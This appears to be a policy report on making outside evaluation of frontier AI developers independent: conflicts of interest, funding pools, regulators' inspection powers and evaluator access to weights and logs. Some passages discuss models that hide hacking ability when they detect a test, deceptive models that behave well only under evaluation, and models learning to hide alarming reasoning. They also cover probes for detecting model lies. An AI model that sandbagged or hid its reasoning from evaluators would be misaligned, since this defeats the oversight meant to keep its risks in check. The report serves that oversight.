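| Pooled audit | Member banks | Member banks | Member banks, under their contracts |
| Skilled-person review | Supervisor, or the firm with its approval | Firm under review | Supervisor |
| Oversight under DORA | Public authorities | Provider, through fees | Public authorities |
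| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

A firm under a skilled-person review pays for it but can't get a more favorable report by refusing to pay or hiring someone else. METR, by contrast, takes no money from Anthropic but needs its permission to return for another evaluation. The skilled person is probably more independent than METR, although a consulting firm in that role may hope for other work from the company it reviews, and the supervisor has to watch for that conflict of interest.

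Audit standards already allow a regulator or another third party to commission an audit. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that the international standard ISAE 3000 distinguishes the party that commissions an audit from the party responsible for what the auditor examines and from the people who rely on the report. In frontier AI, the developer usually commissions an evaluation of itself, and the public relies on the result. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, treats this as normal. Its guidance lets developers bring in assessors at the times and depths that the developers think most likely to produce useful results.

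### METR's ties to developers

Amodei compared the evaluators he promised to embed to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right about METR's powers. A bank that sent its supervisors home would risk its licence, whereas Anthropic would risk only bad publicity if it did the same to METR.

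Gyges also quotes METR's warning that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similarly close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The ties extend to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, since people who have trained a frontier model know where the problems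 are likely to be, and few people outside the labs have trained one.

METR's November review is some evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism, because it reported that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But one critical finding can't show what an evaluator would do if its findings threatened a major release.

### Accenture's billion dollars

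Accenture's position is very different. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

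Spread evenly, the two investments come to at least $400 million a year. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so this would pay for 400 of them, while METR had six people with employee-like access in October. The investment figures are only expected amounts, and some of the money will surely go to other things, but no evaluator funded by donations is likely to match them.

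Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, so a developer cannot punish it by cutting its fee.

Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic may be a more serious conflict than the fee. Anthropic said in October that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on one client for its survival, but Stanciuc notes that it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other businesses adopt Claude, and Anthropic said that about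 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. If Faculty's evaluators published something alarming about Claude, their Accenture colleagues would find it harder to sell services built on it.

Accenture uses Claude heavily, so it also has a reason to want Claude's faults found, like a bank with its cloud provider. Unlike the bank, though, Accenture earns fees from persuading other companies to use the same product. Arthur Andersen is a closer comparison, because it approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

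### The Forum's letter and AEF-1

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 people signed an open letter whose first condition Accenture would struggle to meet. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on developers to use evaluators that have no "other significant commercial business with them", and not to own or govern an evaluator or make its payment depend on what it finds. It does not rule out paying evaluators.

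The other four conditions concern how the evaluation works. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Developers should redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and intellectual property. This is narrower than Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. Developers should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue despite them. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

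The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Those three organisations could gain from a rule that excludes large consultancies, but the rule is still sensible. A more important weakness is that the letter lets the developer choose the evaluator. A developer could choose an organisation that meets all five conditions because it is known for mild reports.

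The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations, as an example of how to codify such terms. AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has adopted it. SecureBio tries to test a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

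The most detailed criticism of the Forum is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), which traces money and jobs among the Forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had comparable backers.

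The comparison is a good test of whether the public will trust these evaluators. It is weaker evidence of whether their findings are biased, and in which direction. An investor in AI companies may want reassuring reports, but a donor who fears a catastrophe may be more receptive to frightening ones.

People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman then discussed in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

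Bak-Coleman reports that one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company, and that METR's report on OpenAI and other developers credits a recent OpenAI employee whose old job does not appear in the checklist. AEF-1 also forbids a developer from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but does not expressly forbid a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work.

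AEF-1 does have a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator would report more than the checklist covers. METR seems to have done so, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's assessment. Readers therefore knew about the conflict but still had to rely on a team that included someone who might soon work for Anthropic. The Forum could easily add questions about recent jobs and pending offers, and bar anyone with either from taking part in the final judgement.

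An evaluator's dependence on future access is harder to fix with a checklist. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop an evaluator from softening its report in the hope of being invited back. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the second post, which came out only on 3 December.

### Who could form a pool

A funding pool would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. Suppose an evaluator gets its entire $20 million budget from a single developer. If that developer ends the contract, the evaluator closes. If five developers instead contribute equally to a pool that pays the evaluator, one developer's withdrawal costs it $4 million, which it could probably survive.

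The banks' pool would be hard to copy because every member already has an audit right in its own contract. An AI pool could be well funded and still have no right to enter any AI developer's premises, so each possible founder would have to get access another way.

Business customers could name the pool's auditor in their contracts and switch to another developer if theirs refused. Their audit rights, like a bank's, would probably cover only the products they buy.

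Insurers have more reason to ask about the whole company. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own capital. The insurer would choose the inspector, and a developer that refused to admit the inspector would have no cover and so could not lawfully operate. This gives the insurer good reason to assess risks carefully up to the policy's limit. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million bears only 1% of a $50 billion disaster, so it has much less reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst cases.

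A government could run the pool itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Assignment is the most valuable part, because developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditor might leave. To prevent this, Congress would need to make membership compulsory or a condition of something developers want, such as government contracts.

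Developers could also set up a fund among themselves. This would be the quickest option, since it needs no legislation and a few companies have most of the money. But the developers would also set the scope of the evaluations, and might all prefer a narrow one. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. According to Curi, some people think this is unlikely because the companies compete fiercely. A rival would be motivated to find faults, but a developer would be especially reluctant to let one near its training methods.

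### Two evaluators with the same blind spot

Developers could also rely less on any one evaluator by hiring two. If each misses a certain flaw 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they use the same method and always fail together, the second evaluator doesn't lower the 20% miss rate.

Real evaluators probably fall in between. Suppose that half the time their methods overlap so much that they succeed or fail together, and otherwise their errors are independent. Two evaluators would then both miss the flaw 12% of the time. Adding a third would reduce this only to 10.4%, whereas three fully independent evaluators would all miss it 0.8% of the time.

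Evaluators have several reasons to share methods. The Frontier Model Forum describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider checks how the developer carried out its own assessment instead of applying a separate method. These can catch careless work, but the outsider may miss whatever the developer's method misses. A network of government AI institutes has also completed its first guidance on best practice, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects to make evaluations easier to compare. Evaluators could get most of that benefit by reporting in the same format while testing in different ways.

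OpenAI's four pilots each have a different subject, so they overlap little. If Apollo Research misses a sign of subversion, Transluce might come across it while reviewing OpenAI's tests, but nobody has assigned a second team to look for it.

There are also few evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have named only six between them, and METR works for both. If METR lost its best staff or had a serious security breach, both developers would lose part of their outside scrutiny at once, much as twenty banks would lose payment services if their shared provider failed.

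### Licensing and inspecting the evaluators

A licence would set minimum standards for skill, security and conflicts of interest. This spring Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five private organisations to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also create licensed verifiers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held on the same subject.

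AI Frontiers objects that under most of these licensing schemes developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, so verifiers could compete by being lenient. Leniency would matter more in Connecticut, where certification will help a company defend itself in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. This would happen, for example, if a company bought a certificate from a lenient verifier and then used it against an injured person. Strict entry requirements could also keep new evaluators out of a field that needs more of them.

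Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the same question has come up in financial auditing. In the United States, an independent board overseen by the government inspects the firms that audit public companies.

A similar board for AI could read the evidence behind an evaluator's report, including the parts the developer redacted. A second group of experts could then check METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals. The board could also plant known flaws in test models and record which evaluators found them. The results would replace the invented 20% with a measured figure and show how often different evaluators miss the same flaws. The board would have to recruit from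 the same small field as the evaluators to do this well, so it would need strict rules on its staff's past employers and job offers.

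## Regulators' legal powers to inspect frontier models

An evaluator inside OpenAI or Anthropic sees what the company has agreed to show. A legislature can override the company's wishes in five main ways. Suppose a regulator hears that a new model performs below its ability at cyberattacks whenever it detects a test.

A duty to publish requires the developer to describe its testing on its website, which gives the regulator the same information as the public. A duty to hire an evaluator gives an outsider access to the model, and the regulator may receive the evaluator's report. A power to demand documents lets the regulator read the original test results and the staff's messages about them, if it knows what to ask for. A power to test lets the regulator's own experts prompt the model. A power to enter premises lets them go to the developer's offices and find records that nobody mentioned.

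Regulators' powers to inspect are stronger than developers' duties to publish, but they achieve little until officials use them, while a duty to publish applies all the time to every developer it covers.

| Law, bill or body | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest form of access |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Officials can test the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer must publish and report |
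| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developer must publish and report |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee | Developer must hire an evaluator, and officials can see its evidence |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Private verifiers evaluate models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Private verifiers evaluate models, and release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test models inside the company |
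| UK AI Security Institute | No statute | Testing by agreement |

### What the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself on either of two grounds, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The first is that the documents were not enough to assess whether the developer complies. The second is a possible systemic risk, roughly a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Evidence of hidden hacking skills would fit the second ground, so the Commission could evaluate the model without first finding the documents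 insufficient.

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific and lists the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Access may also extend to everything the developer's employees have. In the example, testers could record the model's activations as it recognised a test, suppress the ones that seemed responsible for the recognition, and see whether its hacking improved. So the Commission can order the employee-like access that OpenAI promised its evaluators but did not fully deliver.

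The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. A developer with a record of the Commission's questions could train the next version of the model to pass its tests.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, and the developer can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. This requirement is stricter than the AEF-1 checklist and could complicate appointments, because METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers. The Commission may still appoint them after weighing those ties.

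If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk under Article 93. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access or disobeys such a requirement faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach of the Act.

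Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act do not give the Commission the right to enter a developer's offices or interview its engineers. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

The Commission has had its evaluation powers since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, and the implementing regulation took effect eight days later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Outsiders will struggle to judge how much the Commission has done so far, because neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires it to announce an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

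### "Appropriate" access in the Code of Practice

The EU relies on its code of practice for general-purpose AI to cover the evaluators that developers hire themselves. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a developer that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one they have shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Signatories must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

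Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the code does not say what each involves. They interpret the three as roughly black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise while one gave its evaluators a chat window and the other gave them full access to the model's internals. "Best practice" is a particularly weak standard when a few companies set the practice, because if they all offer a chat window, each can cite the others to justify doing the same.

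The code does not limit what the Commission can demand for its own evaluations.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also report how far it used outside evaluators, though it may lawfully report that it used none. It must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's incident-reporting duty was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in.

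New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has requirements similar to California's but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. It also creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. The department's bank examiners can visit a bank and read its files, but the AI office will depend mostly on what developers publish and report.

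### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

Six US House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) groups developers into tiers by revenue and spending. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also retain a verifier, a private organisation with a federal licence, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and would also review models that the developer uses only internally.

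Auditors and verifiers would both be entitled to timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A verifier that suspected a model had a hidden hacking ability could ask for an earlier checkpoint, and a developer that refused would risk a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If OpenAI refuses a similar request from Transluce, the only appeal is within OpenAI's own structure.

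The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce a finding, and could see the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. The developer would publish a redacted version, and the department could review redactions that seemed too broad.

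The bill has weaknesses too. A developer could forbid its annual auditor to take notes or make copies, restrictions much like those the Federal Reserve's examiners encountered at Amazon, but any restrictions the developer placed on a verifier would have to be reasonable and narrow. Officials themselves would have no right to test a model or enter a building. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days, but would depend largely on verifiers and developers for the evidence.

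Developers would also choose their own verifiers. To discourage leniency, the bill would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. Losing a licence is a severe penalty, but it would come only after the failure, and the bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

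The July text would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI audits, including any requirement to give auditors access to weights or training data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of the clause's targets. States could not require stronger access for auditors if the federal access right proved too weak.

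### The December proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the revised bill.

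Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill also relies on private verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This could put the regulator in a much stronger position, because it could presumably withhold approval until it had seen enough. Under the July FRONTIER text, officials who were refused access would have to go to court.

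The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the developer's own staff. It is the only one of the three with formal backing from both parties. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, by which time a developer may have replaced its main model several times. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory government testing in 2025, under the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

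The White House is trying to get developers to hire evaluators without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects companies to go along with such requests because they don't want to risk their stock market listings or their relations with the administration. That may work for now, but the pressure will last only as long as the White House stays interested. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups called for mandatory audits because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

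### The UK institute's position

The British government created the AI Security Institute in 2023 as part of a ministry, without an Act of Parliament. The institute gets access to models through agreements with developers, and this access can be extensive. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards and versions of models that don't refuse harmful requests.

A developer that refused the institute access would break no law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the institute still needs developers' consent. British bank supervisors therefore have more legal power over Amazon's cloud services than the institute has over any frontier model.

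### How these powers compare with DORA

| | DORA | AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Designation as a critical provider | Insufficient documents or a systemic risk | Developer's size, then every six months or on official order |
| Reach abroad | Through an EU subsidiary; visits abroad need consent | Models on the EU market, wherever the developer is | Developers in US interstate or foreign commerce |
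| On-site entry | By officials | None | By auditors and verifiers |
| Sanction | Up to 1% of average daily turnover, for up to six months | Up to 3% of annual turnover; withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation per day; suspension of the model |
| Secrecy | Findings normally confidential | Business secrets protected unless there is an overriding interest in disclosure | Redacted report published; officials' files exempt from freedom-of-information requests |

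Distance is less of an obstacle to inspecting AI models than to inspecting data centres. An examiner has to travel to Virginia to inspect a backup generator there, and under DORA the provider can refuse. The Commission can test a Californian model from Brussels over a network connection. It then needs to know that the model it is testing is the one customers use, which is a good reason to ask for access to the hosting servers as well. Remote testing can't replace talking to engineers, however, and DORA gives examiners stronger interview powers because they can interview anyone who consents.

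The AI Act allows larger fines than DORA. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion under the AI Act and about €500 million under DORA. The Commission can also order a developer to fix a dangerous model, while DORA's overseers can only recommend fixes. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty is a fixed sum, so it matters less to larger companies. A developer that only just reached the top tier's spending threshold would spend about $9 million a day on AI, and could probably afford a penalty of $1 million a day for a while to protect a secret it valued highly.

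SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent of an inspection, and the UK institute needs consent at every stage. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to DORA because officials would work on the premises. Under MONITOR, a developer could not release its model without approval, which is the sanction most like a bank supervisor's.

### Too few experts

Leicht argues that the American government lacks the expertise to oversee developers directly. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has talented staff but is caught up in the department's politics. Several agencies also want control of AI policy, so expertise built up in one could go to waste if another won. Engineers might also stop talking freely once an official joined their chat channel. Leicht proposes that the government send in private evaluators, who already know the companies and could work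 for whichever agency won.

Leicht also thinks that placing government evaluators inside companies is too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in private firms. The comparison is strained, because federal examiners have long worked continuously with the largest American banks without running them. Leicht's point about expertise is harder to answer, but private evaluators only partly solve the problem, because someone in government still has to read their reports and notice if the evaluators become too friendly with the companies they evaluate. Leicht concedes this and replies that overseeing evaluators is easier than overseeing training runs. That is probably right, but the government would still need enough experts to repeat some of the tests itself, and the July FRONTIER text gives officials no access to do so.

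### Leaks

Every regulator with access to model weights is another target for thieves. Charnock and colleagues argue that precautions from other industries could reduce this risk. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, limits on what each tester can open, on-site reading rooms, and a log of each user's actions.

The audit trail is hard to reconcile with the Commission's power to switch off a developer's logging. Nobody can trace a leak without a log, but a developer that keeps the log can use it to study the test. The Commission could avoid both problems by keeping the log itself and letting an independent official examine it after a suspected leak.

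### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. They can get one without evidence of a particular violation by showing that the visit follows a neutral inspection plan. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a demand for guest records before they face a penalty for refusing. An AI law could meet these requirements with warrants and quick hearings. Stationing government evaluators permanently at a company is harder to justify than a single visit, although Congress could try to make accepting them a condition of a licence.

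The Fourth Amendment may apply even if private evaluators inspect the models. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railways because the government had required or encouraged them. The court still upheld the tests on safety grounds, which suggests that it might also uphold a law requiring audits of dangerous models.

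Companies can also object to what the government makes them disclose. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that a requirement to write an assessment of catastrophic risk also forces it to express opinions. The argument is weaker against a demand for existing test results, which are facts the company has already recorded.

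In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. The ruling gives regulators a reason to keep a developer's methods private, but it does not prevent them from demanding to see those methods.

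## Access to weights, logs and training data

Even with a legal right to examine a developer, someone must still decide what an evaluator may open, on whose machine, and what they may take off the premises. The answers differ for weights, logs and training data because each can leak in different ways.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit into a few sentences. Weights are an extreme case of the first kind. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the developer let evaluators send out no more than 100 megabytes of results a day, copying the model would take about 27 years. But no network limit would stop an evaluator from memorising a sentence about how the developer filters its training data. The standard protection for secrets of that size is a non-disclosure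 agreement.

### Testing weights without holding a copy

Evaluators want to work with a model's weights to find out what it could do if someone removed its safeguards or trained it further, and whether its internal workings match its behaviour. Checking the internal workings is becoming more important. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that a deceptive model which recognises tests could appear harmless during them and behave differently afterwards, so evaluators need white-box access as well as outputs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for more than black-box access, and discuss how to provide it remotely without exposing the developer's data.

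An evaluator can do nearly all of this without having a copy of the weights. The evaluator sends instructions to the developer's server, which runs the computations and returns the results. To train the model further, the evaluator supplies examples, and the server trains a temporary version that the developer later deletes.

An evaluator with its own copy of the model could run tests without the developer watching and repeat them after the developer had retired the model. A contract can provide most of these benefits if the developer agrees not to record the tests and to keep the tested version available. Charnock and colleagues point out that other researchers can replicate an evaluation only if they can still use the same model after updates have replaced it. These promises burden the developer less than the risk of a stolen copy, so giving evaluators a copy is hard to justify for ordinary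 evaluations.

Testing through an interface carries smaller risks. Charnock and colleagues note that the scores a model gives to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its design. A tester who can switch off the safety filters also learns how to get around them, and a malicious tester could use the unfiltered model to plan a cyberattack. The developer therefore has good reason to vet testers and limit what each can do, even if it never hands over the weights.

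Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have information to protect, such as test questions they may need to hide from the developer. The European Commission can do this by having the developer's logging switched off.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, could protect both sides. The developer sends in encrypted weights and the evaluator encrypted questions, and the processor decrypts both only inside the enclave. It then releases the kind of result both sides agreed to in advance. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on NVIDIA's H100 chips, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Until enclaves can handle a frontier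 model, evaluators will mostly have to use the developer's ordinary servers and trust its promise not to watch.

### What a look inside is worth

What an evaluator gains from seeing a model's internals depends on the question, and Goyal and colleagues measured the gain for three questions. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. For every combination of access, number of queries and network size, they repeated the training 64 times with different random choices.

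The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, for each of 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). The gap can range from 0 to 1. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Access to the models' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because anyone who can send enough queries can calculate the two averages from the model's outputs.

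The other two tasks used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. With ten lies and ten honest replies there are 100 possible pairs, so a probe that ranks 90 of them correctly scores 0.90. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

In the second task, the probe had to detect a cheating developer. The auditor sent a query to one of 1,500 small classifiers, and the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different query. A probe that saw only the final yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100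 per model. This is the study's clearest evidence for demanding access to internals, since a developer can easily swap one answer for another but would find it harder to fake every layer of the calculation behind it.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models. The researchers used existing transcripts in which the model was sometimes instructed to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows average scores, with the top-left figure calculated from the reported gain.

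| Transcripts for training the probe | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer improved results slightly more than a 30-fold increase in transcripts did, and the best results needed both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. An evaluator negotiating access for this purpose should therefore press hard for one layer and give up the rest if the developer objects. If the developer refuses even one layer, more transcripts would make up much of the loss.

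These averages combine very different results for different models. With only the reply text, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the maximum data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one setting, where the model dishonestly changed its answer because the user had mentioned a harmful purpose, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data generally made performance on new lies slightly worse when the probe had access to hidden layers, and more access sometimes made it worse too. Goyal and colleagues suggest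 that the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training data, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it is set to catch 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The detector catches 90 of them but also flags 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of the replies it flags are lies.

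Goyal and colleagues tested access to activations but not to logs or training data, and they left direct access to weights for future work. They cite an auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, the comparison does not show how much each contributed, but it is a good reason not to judge the value of access to training data by results about activations.

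### Logs

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. One is that its models never tried to subvert their developer while working inside the company. Only logs of that work can support this claim.

Logs can also show how a developer responded to signs of a problem. Apollo Research describes a developer that notices alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and responds by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly may teach the model to hide its alarming reasoning. Apollo Research therefore wants developers to record each such decision, along with what prompted it, and show the record to an outside reviewer. Developers can grant this request relatively easily because a decision record exposes fewer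 secrets than training data. However, nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much.

A leaked log may expose customers' conversations or employees' private messages, and privacy law may restrict who can read them. It may also help an attacker by showing which behaviour the developer's monitors miss. A large collection of a model's written reasoning would help a competitor train an imitation, and even a single line can reveal a training method.

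Supervised reading on the developer's premises reduces these risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving evaluators company devices that the developer secures and monitors. But people can read only a tiny part of the logs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

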